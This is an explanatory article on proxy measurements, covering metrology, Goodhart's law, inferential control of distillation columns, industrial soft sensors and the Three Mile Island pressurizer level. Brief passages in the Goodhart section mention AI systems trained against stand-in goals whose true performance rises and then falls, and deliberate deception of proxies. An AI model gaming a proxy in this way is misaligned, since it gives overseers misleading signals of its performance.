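# Proxy measurements for monitoring and steering complex systems: when indirect signals mislead

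## What a proxy measurement is and how it can go wrong

A proxy measurement is a measurement of one quantity taken to learn about another. The height of a mercury column stands in for temperature, and exam marks stand in for what pupils have learned. Plant operators, pilots and nurses watching bedside monitors work from such signals all day. AI developers have come to depend on them too, when they train a chatbot on its users' ratings or judge a model by its test score. Most proxies work well most of the time, but when one stops tracking the quantity it stands for, its readings can look exactly like those of a working proxy.

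The target quantity is what people want to know or control. Metrologists, who study measurement, call it the measurand, and their official vocabulary defines it as the quantity someone intends to measure. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on that vocabulary, concludes that an analyst must first think clearly about what the quantity is. A proxy is any measurable signal that takes the target's place, usually because the target is out of reach or takes too long or costs too much to measure. Using a proxy is a legitimate way to measure. OIML's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), from the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, starts from the observation that people often infer the measurand from other quantities, using a model that connects them.

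### From a reading to an estimate

A spring balance, one of the guide's own examples, has all the parts. The target is the mass *m* of an object and the proxy is the extension *X* of the spring. At rest the pull of the spring, *kX*, equals the weight, *mg*, where *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. So

*m* = *kX* / *g*.

To find the rule that turns centimetres into kilograms, people usually hang known masses on the hook and mark where the pointer stops. This is calibration, which means fixing the rule from cases in which both proxy and target are known. JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the official vocabulary, defines it in two steps. The first relates known values to the indications they produce, and the second uses that relation to get a value from an indication. For example, a technician who calibrates a load cell applies known forces and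 records the voltages. The person who later uses the cell has a voltage and wants a force, so they need the inverse of the technician's curve.

A reference measurement is a slower, more expensive or rarer measurement that people trust enough to check the proxy against, such as weighing the same object in a standards laboratory. The operating range is the set of conditions under which the calibration was made or has been shown to hold. For the balance, the range ends where the spring stops stretching in proportion to the load. Past that point the balance still gives readings, but the calibration no longer applies to them.

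Written generally, with *q* for the target and *p* for the proxy,

*p* = *f*(*q*, *d*) + *e*.

Here *d* stands for disturbances, which are unmeasured influences on the proxy, the target or both, and *e* is random noise. Reading the proxy means solving this equation for *q*, which requires a value for *d*. Because *d* is unmeasured, that value is an assumption. Users of a spring balance assume a value of *g*, even if they don't realize it. Gravity is about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator, so a balance calibrated at the equator reads about half a percent heavy at the pole, even though it is working properly.

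The simplest case shows how large the error is. Let *p* = *aq* + *bd* + *e*, and let the user assume that the disturbance has its usual value *d*₀. The estimate is then (*p* − *bd*₀)/*a*, and it misses the true value by

(*b*/*a*)(*d* − *d*₀) + *e*/*a*.

Averaging many readings reduces the noise term but not the disturbance term. The ratio *b*/*a* compares how strongly the disturbance moves the proxy with how strongly the target does, so engineers who can choose among candidate variables look for one with a small ratio.

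If people can measure a disturbance, they can add it to the estimator, which is the formula or model that computes the target from one or more measured signals. Engineers also call an estimator a soft sensor. If people know that a disturbance exists but not its size or sign, the OIML guide tells them to leave the estimate alone and widen its stated uncertainty. A disturbance that nobody has thought of is harder to handle, because the stated uncertainty leaves it out too. This can happen even in the best weighings. When a laboratory compares a stainless steel standard with a platinum-iridium one, the two differ in size, so their centres of gravity sit at different heights, where gravity differs very slightly. A model that leaves this out is wrong by about 3 micrograms, as large as the uncertainty the laboratory would otherwise report.

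### Watching and steering

Monitoring means watching a proxy to learn about the target. Steering means acting to move the proxy, or to hold it at a chosen value, in the hope that the target will follow. A control system's controlled variable is the measured variable it holds at a set value. In a system that steers by proxy, the controlled variable is the proxy.

On a bright afternoon, the sun might warm a room thermometer near a window to 3 °C above the air temperature. Someone reading it would believe the room is at 23 °C when it is at 20 °C, but the error would not affect the room itself. If the same sensor controlled the heating, with a set value of 20 °C, the controller would cut the heat until the sensor read 20 °C. The error would then cool the room to 17 °C, while the display held steady at 20 °C.

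By the same algebra, if a controller holds *p* at a fixed value, every change in *d* forces a change in *q* of −(*b*/*a*) times its size. In the records from before anyone connected the heating, the sensor reading and the room temperature are strongly correlated. Afterwards the room temperature varies but the sensor reading hardly does, so the correlation disappears, even though the physics linking air to sensor has not changed. In other systems the action damages the link itself, as when a person warms the sensor with a hand to make the heating switch off.

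### How a proxy misleads

Six things can go wrong, often in combination:

- A disturbance moves the proxy without the target, or the target without the proxy.
- The system leaves the operating range, where the calibration rule need not hold.
- The proxy lags, so that it reflects the target as it was some time ago.
- The relation between proxy and target drifts slowly after calibration.
- A common-cause failure makes several supposedly independent instruments wrong together.
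- Someone puts pressure on the proxy itself and moves it by a route that bypasses the target.

The risk of using a rule outside its operating range depends on how the rule was derived. The OIML guide gives the example of a chemical method whose true calibration curve is not straight. It fits five calibration points with a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic and a formula from theory. The theoretical formula clearly does better than the others on two further samples outside the span of those points. The guide therefore permits cautious extrapolation from theory but warns against extrapolating from curves chosen only because they fit the data.

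Lag is easy to underestimate because people usually calibrate instruments under steady conditions, where even a slow sensor can read accurately. A thermometer warms at a rate proportional to the gap between its temperature and that of its surroundings. Its time constant, the time it takes to cover 63% of a sudden change, sets the proportion. When the temperature changes steadily, the reading equals the true temperature minus the time constant multiplied by the rate of change (Burt and Baker, 2025, *Improved time constant of a newly released air temperature sensor*).

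Suppose a sensor has a time constant of five minutes and sits in a fluid whose temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. The error settles at

5 min × 2 °C/min = 10 °C too low.

Once the gap between them settles, the sensor warms at the same rate as the fluid, 2 °C a minute. With a five-minute time constant, it must be 10 °C cooler than the fluid to warm that fast. The gap takes time to develop. If both start at 20 °C, then after five minutes the fluid is at 30 °C and the sensor at 23.7 °C; after half an hour the fluid is at 80 °C and the sensor at 70 °C. Godfrey, in *Dynamic Performance Characteristics*, a university lecture on weather instruments, works through the general solution and notes that the output never catches up with the input. An operator told to act at 100 °C would therefore act when the sensor reads 100 °C and the fluid is already at 110 °C.

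A sensor's time constant varies with air speed, so adding the missing product back using a single fixed value would not fully correct the reading. The fast air thermometer that Burt and Baker tested had a time constant of 10.7 seconds in air moving at 1 metre per second and 17.1 seconds at 0.2 metres per second, which is closer to the air speed inside an ordinary weather screen. It was the only one of 41 commercial sensors to meet the World Meteorological Organization's 20-second guideline at the higher speed.

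Drift happens over a longer time. JCGM's entry *4.21 instrumental drift* limits the term to changes in the instrument, but the relation between proxy and target can also shift because the process around the instrument has changed, and the result is the same for the person reading the dial. Drift need not do harm if somebody keeps making reference measurements. The OIML guide describes an electrical resistance standard that rose by about 0.8 parts per million over 20 calibrations in 15 years. The rise was so nearly linear that the laboratory could predict the value between calibrations. It could not have detected the drift from the first calibration alone.

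Extra instruments protect against a fault in one of them, but not against a common-cause failure, which affects them all. The guide illustrates the arithmetic with a shared error rather than a failure. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. If the ten errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would be uncertain by only 0.32 ohm. Ten instruments that share a source of error may therefore agree with one another and still be little better evidence than one.

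### Goodhart's law

The literature on how proxies fail when they are used for control began with monetary policy. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper on the new practice of setting targets for the money supply. "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", Goodhart suggested, "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, Goodhart has called this a throwaway remark. It is now called Goodhart's law, and most people know it from a later paraphrase, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure.

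Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity the law describes may be genuine, rather than a coincidence in the data, and still depend on the institutions in force when people collected the figures.

Goodhart's phrase "tend to collapse" does not explain how the collapse happens. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, though they concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Most of the examples below come from basketball, where height is a fair proxy for ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also uses basketball in its announcement of the work, *New paper* (2018).

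The regressional variant of Goodhart's law requires only random error in the proxy. If the proxy equals the target plus such an error, selecting the highest proxy values favors large errors as well as large target values. For example, a seven-foot man chosen at random is probably a worse basketball player than the best professional, who may be well short of seven feet. If the target and the error are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a candidate who scores 4 on the proxy has an expected target value of only 2. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because it applies to every inexact measure. A critical post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that it isn't Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some force, because in this simple model the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected target value, and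 the only mistake is to treat the score as the target value itself.

In the extremal variant, the relation between proxy and target again breaks down outside the operating range, but here selecting for high proxy values pushes the system out of that range. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

The causal variant arises when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and so changes the relation between the proxy and what it stands for. Thick soles, for example, raise a player's measured height but don't help the team. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who places windmills using a map of wind speeds and builds so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the planner understood everything correctly, because the map was accurate until the windmills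 were built.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with different aims. For example, aspiring professional players who know that scouts want tall players may lie about their height. In the standard story, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant call this a supposed event. Lenders face the same problem. Hennessy (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, argues that using machine learning to allocate resources such as consumer credit is directly subject to Goodhart's law, and that statisticians who ignore the costs of manipulation choose models that are worse for society.

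The regressional and extremal effects can occur when people only select among existing cases by their proxy values, whereas the causal effect requires them to change something. The four effects also occur together and can look alike from outside, since in each the proxy improves and the target does not keep up. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) therefore insist on evidence of the mechanism before anyone applies one of the four labels to an AI system. That seems right because the remedies differ. For example, better calibration data may fix an extremal failure but will do little against deliberate deception.

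### Why a high correlation is not enough

Suppose a plant's records show a proxy and its target moving together for ten years, with a correlation of 0.95. This does not show that raising the proxy will raise the target, because the same correlation could arise if the proxy influences the target, the target influences the proxy, or something else drives both. Only in the first case can one expect a change made to the proxy to change the target. In a measuring instrument, the influence nearly always runs from target to proxy, because the instrument works by responding to what it measures. Turning a barometer's needle, for example, does not change the air pressure, however closely the needle normally follows it.

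Another limitation is that the records come from a period when people made little or no effort to change the proxy's value, so they contain few or no cases of the kind that a strong effort would produce.

Maximizing a proxy can still work in some cases. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines when it fails, using examples small enough to check by hand. Suppose the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*, say happiness plus beauty, and only *x* is easy to measure, so it serves as the proxy. Neither quantity can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Someone who starts with 3 of each and maximizes *x* alone ends with about 4.25 of *x* and no *y*, so the true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from 2 of each, the same policy raises the true value from 4 to about 4.25. With a different constraint and different weights, the situation with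 the highest proxy value can also have the highest true value.

Whether maximizing a proxy does harm depends on how much of the unmeasured good must be given up, and from what starting point. Neth's more familiar example is a university department that maximizes its publication count. Research improves at first, but then the staff begin to flood the journals with variations on the same paper. In the department's early years, the correlation between publication count and research quality would have been high and genuine, but it would not have shown the count at which quality would start to fall. To find that point, someone would have had to raise the count in steps and have competent people read the papers at each step. Experimenters have measured a similar rise and fall in AI systems trained against a simplified stand-in for the real goal.

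## Distillation columns: temperature in place of composition

Few people choose proxies as deliberately as chemical engineers, who developed much of their method on the distillation column. A column is a tall vessel with a stack of perforated trays that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The mixture enters near the middle. A heater at the bottom, the reboiler, boils part of the liquid. A condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid; some of this leaves as product, and the rest, the reflux, runs back down the column. On every tray, the rising vapour bubbles through the falling liquid. The component that boils more easily, called the light component, tends to leave with the vapour, while the heavy component tends to stay in the liquid, so each tray is richer in the light component than the tray below it. Operators adjust the purity of the two products mainly through the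 reflux and the boilup, the flow of vapour from the reboiler.

The target quantity is the composition of a product, for example the percentage of butanol left in ethanol. A gas chromatograph can measure it directly. *A Tutorial on Inferential Control and its Applications* (Joseph, 1999) describes these instruments as expensive and difficult to maintain and calibrate, and attributes their delay to the time needed to purge the sample line and heat the sample. During that delay, the column may send a good deal of impure product to the tank before anyone sees the result.

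A thermometer on a tray is cheap and fast. Its reading also has a sound physical relationship to composition, because at a given pressure the boiling temperature of a two-component liquid depends only on its composition. In an ethanol and butanol column, for instance, the temperature might run from about 118 °C on the bottom tray, which holds nearly pure butanol, to about 78 °C on the top tray, which holds nearly pure ethanol. With three or more components, temperature is a less reliable indicator, since liquids of different composition can boil at the same temperature.

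### Which tray to measure

A thermometer right beside the product is often a poor guide to composition, because the products are often very pure and the temperature there hardly varies. If temperature changed in proportion to composition over those 40 °C, one percentage point of impurity would change the reading by 0.4 °C, and halving an impurity from 0.4% to 0.2% would change it by 0.08 °C. *The dos and don'ts of distillation column control* (Skogestad, 2006) gives 0.5 °C as a typical error for a temperature measurement, about six times that last change.

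Several trays in from the end of the column, the composition changes steeply from tray to tray, so a small shift in the column's profile moves the temperature by whole degrees. But the temperature there also depends on the feed composition and on the purity of the product at the other end. *Composition Estimator in a Pilot-Plant Distillation Column Using Multiple Temperatures* (Mejdell and Skogestad, 1991) describes the choice of tray as a compromise between these considerations. Changes in pressure and traces of components other than the two being separated are further reasons to avoid measuring near the ends.

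The compromise is very hard to strike in columns where the components separate easily and the products are very pure, because nearly all of the temperature drop occurs across a few trays. A thermometer in that region gives an excellent signal, but a small disturbance can move the region past it, and then the reading barely responds. In 1971, Luyben suggested tracking the region with an average of many tray temperatures instead.

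Pressure is a disturbance because higher pressure raises the boiling temperature without any change in composition. It raises all the tray temperatures by about the same amount. Suppose the tray of interest warms by 3 °C, while a tray whose composition barely changes warms by 1 °C. The shared 1 °C comes from pressure, and the remaining 2 °C from composition. A controller that uses the difference between the two temperatures is therefore largely unaffected by pressure, though it requires one more thermometer.

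That correction works only within a limited operating range. *Distillation Control*, a talk on industrial columns at a 2018 meeting of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a benzene tower whose engineers used a temperature difference to track impurities at the bottom. *Distillation Control* (2018) reports that the difference became useless as a proxy when the tower received more energy, because its relation to the impurity level reversed. In a toluene tower, the relation between temperature and composition was a parabola, so two different compositions gave the same temperature. A controller on the wrong side of the peak pushes the composition further from its target.

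### When a steady temperature means a steady product

Even on a well-chosen tray, keeping the temperature constant keeps the composition constant only if, as Joseph derives, the disturbance and the operator's correction affect temperature and composition in a similar way. Suppose one more unit of reboiler heat raises the tray temperature by 2 °C and lowers the impurity of the bottom product by 0.4 percentage points. If a change in the feed lowers the temperature by 1 °C and raises the impurity by 0.2 points, the controller adds half a unit of heat, which returns both to their original values. If the feed change instead raises the impurity by 0.5 points for the same drop in temperature, the controller still adds half a unit of heat. The temperature returns to its set value, but the product retains 0.3 points of extra impurity that the temperature reading doesn't show.

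Joseph remarks that the condition often fails. Partial cancellation can still help a great deal. In *Selection of Control Structure and Temperature Location for Two-Product Distillation Columns*, Hori and Skogestad compare ways of controlling a column using only flows and temperatures, judging each by how far the product compositions deviate from their intended values after disturbances. Skogestad's survey gives such figures for a simulated two-component column with 40 stages and 1% impurity in each product. When the operator fixes the reflux and the boilup and controls no temperature, the combined relative deviation is 63.4. It drops to 0.92 if the boilup is adjusted to hold the temperature six stages below the feed and the reflux is kept in proportion to the feed. Holding two temperatures, one in each half of the column, reduces it to 0.53. A badly chosen combination, holding a temperature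 near the top and fixing the flow of bottom product, leaves it at 29.9.

Much of the improvement comes from stopping the column's composition profile from drifting. Even with the pressure and liquid levels under control, the profile can move slowly up or down until light material comes out of the bottom or heavy material out of the top. Skogestad calls such a column "practically unstable" and recommends a fast temperature controller for most columns, partly to keep the profile in place.

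### Loss as the test of a controlled variable

A plant's owners want purity because it earns money, and extra purity costs energy. Skogestad (2000), in *Plantwide control*, therefore judges a controlled variable by its effect on cost. Let *u* be the quantity that the operator can adjust, such as the boilup, and *d* the disturbances. Every combination has an operating cost *J*(*u*, *d*), and for every *d* some setting gives the lowest possible cost, *J*<sub>opt</sub>(*d*). The loss is the gap between them:

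*L* = *J*(*u*, *d*) − *J*<sub>opt</sub>(*d*).

To keep the loss at zero, someone would have to measure every disturbance and recalculate the best setting whenever one changed. Skogestad instead looks for a variable that can be held constant while the loss stays acceptably small. He calls this self-optimizing control and compares it to baking, where a cook who follows the recipe's oven temperature and time gets a good cake without measuring how well baked it is. Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala note in their review of the field, *Self-Optimizing Control*, that plants used such variables, for example a constant ratio between two flows, long before the theory existed.

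The loss comes from two separate errors, which Halvorsen, Skogestad and colleagues call the setpoint error and the implementation error in *Optimal Selection of Controlled Variables*. The setpoint error arises because a disturbance changes the variable's best value while the controller keeps holding the old one. The implementation error arises because the controller does not hold the old value exactly, usually because the instrument is slightly inaccurate.

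Skogestad's requirements for a good controlled variable follow from this. Its best value should hardly change when disturbances occur, it should be possible to measure and control accurately, and it should respond strongly to changes in *u*. If a plant needs several controlled variables, they should not be closely correlated. A variable can meet the first requirement perfectly and still be useless. For example, the fractions of the three components in a mixture always add up to 1, whatever the disturbance, but changing *u* cannot affect their sum either.

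The need for a strong response takes a little algebra. Near the optimum the cost curve is roughly a parabola, so the loss grows with the square of the error in *u*. If the controlled variable changes by *G* for each unit of *u*, an error *e* in the controlled variable produces an error of *e*/*G* in *u*, and so

*L* ≈ ½*k*(*e*/*G*)²,

where *k* describes how sharply the cost curves. The expected size of *e* is the variable's span, which is the spread of its best value under the expected disturbances plus the measurement error. Since *k* is the same for every candidate, an engineer can rank the candidates by *G* divided by span and pick the largest.

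Take two trays, with invented but plausible figures:

| | Tray near the end | Tray further in |
|---|---|---|
| Response to one more unit of boilup (*G*) | 1 °C | 8 °C |
| Spread of the best temperature under disturbances | 0.1 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Measurement error | 0.5 °C | 0.5 °C |
| Span | 0.6 °C | 2.0 °C |
| *G* divided by span | 1.7 | 4.0 |

The inner tray is still the better choice, even though disturbances upset its temperature fifteen times as much as the end tray's. Its total error of 2.0 °C corresponds to 0.25 units of boilup, whereas the end tray's 0.6 °C corresponds to 0.6 units. The loss is proportional to the square of the boilup error, so it is almost six times as large for the end tray. With perfect thermometers, the end tray would be better, because a unit of boilup would change its temperature by 10 times the remaining error, compared with 5.3 times for the inner tray. Skogestad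 gives measurement error as the main reason engineers rarely control temperatures near the ends of a column.

His own toy example is more extreme. The aim is to minimize (*u* − *d*)², and both the disturbance *d* and the measurement error can be as large as 1. One candidate, 0.1(*u* − *d*), has a best value of zero under every disturbance, but a measurement error of 1 shifts *u* by 10, so its worst loss is 100. The worst loss is only 0.36 for another candidate, 10*u* − 5*d*, even though its best value changes with the disturbance.

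The ratio is a quick screen. For a final decision, Skogestad computes the loss under each disturbance, as he does for a column that separates propylene from propane. The propylene leaves at the top and has to be at least 99.5% pure. It is always most profitable to operate at that limit, so the plant should control the top purity directly. The remaining choice is what else to hold constant. The column earns about $4.50 a minute, and Skogestad accepts a loss of up to 4 cents a minute, or about $20,000 a year.

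Holding the share of the feed that leaves at the top at its normal 63.9% fails when the propylene in the feed falls from 65% to 50%, because there is too little propylene to fill that flow at the required purity. When the feed composition changes, holding the composition of the bottom product constant costs about 2 cents a minute, while holding the ratio of reflux to feed constant costs less than 1 cent. The ratio, a proxy, does better than a direct measurement of the bottom product would because the best bottom composition shifts with the feed. However, a 20% error in the ratio costs 12 cents a minute, compared with 1 cent for a 20% error in the bottom composition. Skogestad still recommends the ratio because composition analysers are often unreliable and expensive, and controlling both products at once is difficult.

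A chemical reactor example in the same paper shows that holding the target itself can be the worst policy. The plant wants as much as possible of an intermediate product, whose concentration rises to a peak and then falls as the amount of liquid in the reactor increases. The peak is 20% under normal conditions, but if a disturbance lowers it, no reactor setting can reach 20%, and a controller told to hold that value will fail. The best variable to hold is the time the liquid spends in the reactor. When Skogestad changes one component of the feed, the ranking of the candidates nearly reverses, and he admits that the reasons are hard to explain physically. Experienced engineers often pick variables by intuition, and this example is a good reason to do the calculation as well.

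### Estimating composition from many temperatures

A column can have a thermometer on every tray, so a controller can use more than one temperature. In *The use of secondary measurements to improve control*, Weber and Brosilow (1972) combined several temperatures with the reflux and steam flows in a linear formula that predicts product quality. On a simulated column with several components, control based on this formula was about as good as control based on instantaneous composition measurements, and far better than holding any single temperature constant. The approach became known as inferential control. According to Joseph, later forms estimate how a disturbance will affect the product, so the controller can start correcting before the product changes.

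Brosilow's estimator takes its coefficients from a model of the process. In an earlier simulation of a high-purity column with 40 trays, Mejdell and Skogestad had found the estimator very sensitive to errors in that model. They preferred to fit the coefficients by regression on matching sets of temperatures and compositions. Because the temperatures in a column rise and fall together, ordinary regression has to separate their effects using tiny differences that are mostly noise. It can produce large coefficients of opposite sign, which magnify noise in later measurements. Mejdell and Skogestad chose partial least squares, which first condenses the temperatures into a few weighted averages that vary strongly and move with the compositions, then fits the compositions to those averages.

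The 1991 experiment used a real column, 12.5 centimetres in diameter with 11 trays, to separate ethanol from butanol. Each tray and the reboiler had a thermocouple. The researchers ran the column at 19 steady states, spread over the range of feeds and purities they cared about. In each run they waited until the temperatures had been constant for at least 10 minutes before taking samples for a gas chromatograph, their reference measurement. They discarded two runs after a consistency check and used the other 17 for calibration. The work took more than a month, and the paper warns that data this good may be very difficult to get from an industrial column.

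From these runs Mejdell and Skogestad built three estimators. The simplest used plain temperatures and compositions. It followed the top product well, but overreacted to changes at the bottom and sometimes gave a negative impurity. The second used the logarithm of the impurity, so its impurity estimates could not be negative. They were excellent for the bottom product but somewhat offset at the top. The third also replaced each temperature with the logarithm of a ratio: its distance from a reference temperature at one end of the column divided by its distance from a reference temperature at the other. This makes the relation between temperature and composition more linear and also compensates for pressure. The third estimator needed only three weighted averages and did well on both products.

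Two more estimators were built from 32 simulated runs. Simulation is attractive because it can cover any combination of feed and purity, including many that would never be allowed in a production plant. The two simulations treated tray efficiency differently, but this made almost no difference to the result.

In the first test, which lasted about an hour, the experimenters varied the feed rate and feed composition by around 30% and analysed samples about every two minutes. The estimators built from experiments used their original coefficients. Those built from simulation needed a correction to their bias (the constant term in the formula), after which they performed reasonably well.

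In the second test, the column was controlled using a simulation-based estimator, whose bias had again been corrected beforehand. The controller brought the estimated compositions to their set values very well. But once the column had moved to a new operating point, the chromatograph showed that the true composition of the bottom product was well away from the estimate. The best experimental estimator, applied to the same temperatures, followed the change much better without any correction.

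Mejdell and Skogestad traced most of the discrepancy to a single coefficient, the one for the tray where the feed enters. By adjusting it, they could make the simulation-based estimator perform excellently in both tests. A likely cause was the simulation's assumption that the feed arrives as liquid exactly at its boiling point, whereas in the real column it arrived at a fixed 91 °C. They had given more thought to the tray efficiencies, but these had little effect.

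The calibration runs were about half a year old by the time of the second test, and Mejdell and Skogestad took the result as a sign that the experimental estimator might never need updating. That seems optimistic as a general lesson, because the test lasted little more than an hour and used a clean two-component mixture. Industrial feeds vary far more, and a plant's equipment ages. Mejdell and Skogestad expected simulation-based estimators to be more useful in practice because good experimental data are so hard to get. They proposed starting from a simulation and correcting it with whatever plant data exist.

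### Keeping a soft sensor accurate

Such estimators, called soft sensors, later came into wide industrial use. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, report a 2009 questionnaire in which companies counted 439 of them, including 331 on distillation columns. Most were simple, with 293 using ordinary multiple regression, 93 partial least squares and only three neural networks.

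The most common problem reported in the survey, at 29% of the answers, was that accuracy deteriorates because the process changes. The burden of collecting data followed at 22%, and the work of building the model at 14%. Poor accuracy from the start accounted for only 7%. So the companies could usually build a soft sensor that worked, but had difficulty keeping it working. A later questionnaire, which Kano and Fujiwara (2013) summarize in *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, also identified process changes as one of the main practical issues.

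The usual remedy is to keep taking reference measurements. A plant with an analyser can use a cascade, in which a fast controller holds the temperature at a set value and a slower one adjusts that value after each new composition measurement. Joseph notes that this can remove a lasting error in composition if disturbances are infrequent enough for the slow controller to settle between them. If they come faster, the slow controller is always correcting for a disturbance that has already passed.

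When a laboratory sample is the only reference, engineers typically use it to update the soft sensor's bias. Suppose an operator draws a sample at 8:00, when the soft sensor reads 0.50% impurity, and at noon the laboratory reports 0.60%. The soft sensor read 0.10 points too low, so the engineer might raise its bias by half the difference, or 0.05 points, in case the laboratory result is slightly off. The engineer has to compare the laboratory result with the 8:00 reading. If the soft sensor has risen to 0.70% by noon, using the noon reading would lower the estimates when they should go up.

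A bias update corrects only some kinds of error. Slides from the Funatsu Laboratory, which develops soft sensors, distinguish a shift in the output, a shift in the input and a change of slope, and give loss of catalyst performance and new raw materials as typical causes. For a linear soft sensor, either kind of shift produces a constant error, which a new bias removes. If the slope changes, a bias that is right at one operating point will be wrong at another, so the engineer has to recalibrate the whole formula.

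Automatic recalibration also has weaknesses. At a Japanese ethylene plant, the laboratory measured the concentration of aromatic compounds in the gasoline from one column, usually once a day, and a soft sensor estimated it between measurements. Kano and Ogawa describe a version that refitted its coefficients after every laboratory result. After about 100 days, the operators changed the pressure of a compressor, and the estimates were consistently off from then on. Gradual refitting cannot keep up with a sudden change. It also fits the soft sensor too closely to recent operation, so after a long steady period its estimates are poor when conditions change.

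Another method builds a small new model for each estimate, using past data in which the variables were related to one another as they are now. On the same records, its typical error over 300 days was 0.90 percentage points, compared with 1.33 for the daily refitting.

All of these corrections assume that the reference measurement is right. Kano and Ogawa point out that plant staff usually blame the soft sensor for any disagreement, although a blocked sampling line can make the analyser wrong. Updating an accurate soft sensor to match the analyser would then make its estimates wrong too. At another ethylene production plant, engineers ran the soft sensor alongside statistical checks on its inputs and used simple rules to decide when to suspect the chromatograph.

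Recalibrating also takes effort, so plants have to decide when to do it. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on a new type of soft sensor, describes two common policies. Where drift is slow, the plant can retrain the model on a schedule, such as daily or weekly. Otherwise it can wait for a trigger, such as prediction errors that stay above a threshold for several consecutive periods. Requiring several periods prevents one odd sample from triggering a retraining, but the soft sensor will have been wrong for a while before anyone acts. Prediction errors can only be measured against laboratory results, so a plant that samples rarely will detect them late.

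Some plants validate a soft sensor before putting it into service and cannot freely retrain it, because any change to its parameters would invalidate the certification. Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, leave the validated model untouched and add a correction to its output. They base the correction on a large language model's reading of the shift logs and maintenance records at the start of each operating period. These records often mention what has changed, such as a different ore or a repaired sensor. The language model estimates how likely each of five faults is, including a constant offset, a change of scale and a hidden change in load, and attaches a confidence to each estimate.

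The system uses the language model's judgements as a starting assumption, which it revises as laboratory results and process signals come in. The language model never predicts product quality itself. When confidence is low, the system gives the assumption less weight. It also limits the size of the correction, and returns to the original soft sensor when the evidence is weak or the plant is too far from any known condition.

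Zong and colleagues tested the method on a mineral thickening process and a public dataset on penicillin fermentation. It cut the average error by more than 20% in the main tests with changed conditions. They did not try it on a distillation column, and they say it still needs longer trials in which the corrected estimates control production. It also depends on usable records, so an unrecorded change would have to show up in the process signals or the next laboratory results.

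## Nuclear reactors: inferring the water level over the core

In a nuclear power reactor, a wrong estimate of the water level over the core can wreck the plant. The core is the bundle of uranium fuel rods that heats the water. Dropping control rods into it stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and giving off heat, at first about 6% as much as the reactor produced before. Only water can carry that heat away fast enough. If the water falls below the tops of the fuel rods, their metal cladding can reach about 1,200 °C and begin to react with steam, which damages the rods and produces hydrogen (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979).

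On the morning of 28 March 1979, the reactor at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost water through an open valve for more than two hours. Its operators believed it had too much water because they were judging by the level in a tank beside the reactor. John Kemeny chaired the inquiry into the accident.

### Why the operators watched the pressurizer

Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor. Its pumps drove water through the core and on to the steam generators, where it boiled water in a separate circuit to make steam for the turbine. The water in the first circuit stayed liquid because it was kept at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The pressurizer, a tall tank connected to one of the pipes carrying hot water from the core, maintained this pressure. It normally held about 23 cubic metres of water with 20 cubic metres of steam above it. Heaters in the tank made more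 steam to raise the pressure, and a cold spray condensed steam to lower it.

No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel. US rules required instruments that could monitor a reactor in an accident, but nobody had taken this to require measuring that level directly, according to a task force report in papers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later released (NRC, 1984). Operators used the water level in the pressurizer instead, which was sound in normal operation.

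To see why, let *W* be the volume of liquid water in the whole circuit, *R* the volume of everything outside the pressurizer, and *S* the volume of any steam in that outside part. The pressurizer holds whatever water is left over:

*P* = *W* − *R* + *S*.

In this equation, *W* is the target, *P* is the proxy, *S* is the disturbance, and *R* is constant. At normal pressure there is no steam outside the pressurizer, so *S* is zero, and every cubic metre of water that leaks out of the circuit lowers *P* by a cubic metre. Heating also makes the water expand, but operators know the temperature and can allow for that.

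The pressurizer at Three Mile Island was 2.1 metres across, so one cubic metre of water changed its level by about 28 centimetres. Suppose the circuit loses 5 cubic metres of water. With no steam outside the pressurizer, the level falls by 1.4 metres. If 8 cubic metres of steam form in the reactor vessel at the same time, they push 8 cubic metres of water towards the pressurizer, and the level instead rises by about 85 centimetres.

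### How the level rose as the water escaped

At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. Less heat was leaving the reactor's water, so it grew hotter and expanded into the pressurizer, and the pressure rose. Within seconds a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. The control rods dropped eight seconds after the pumps stopped, and the pressure began to fall. At 13 seconds the valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

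*Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications* (Anderson, 1986), a study by the government contractor EG&G Idaho, reconstructed how the level then changed. The gauge covered 1,016 centimetres, and the operators normally kept the level between 508 and 660. The level was 569 just before the accident. As the water cooled and shrank after the shutdown, the level dropped to 401 within a minute, then began to climb by about 150 centimetres a minute.

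The climb had ordinary causes at first. The operators had increased the flow of a pump that added water. The steam generators were also boiling dry because the valves on their emergency water supply were closed. As a result, the reactor's water was warming and expanding again.

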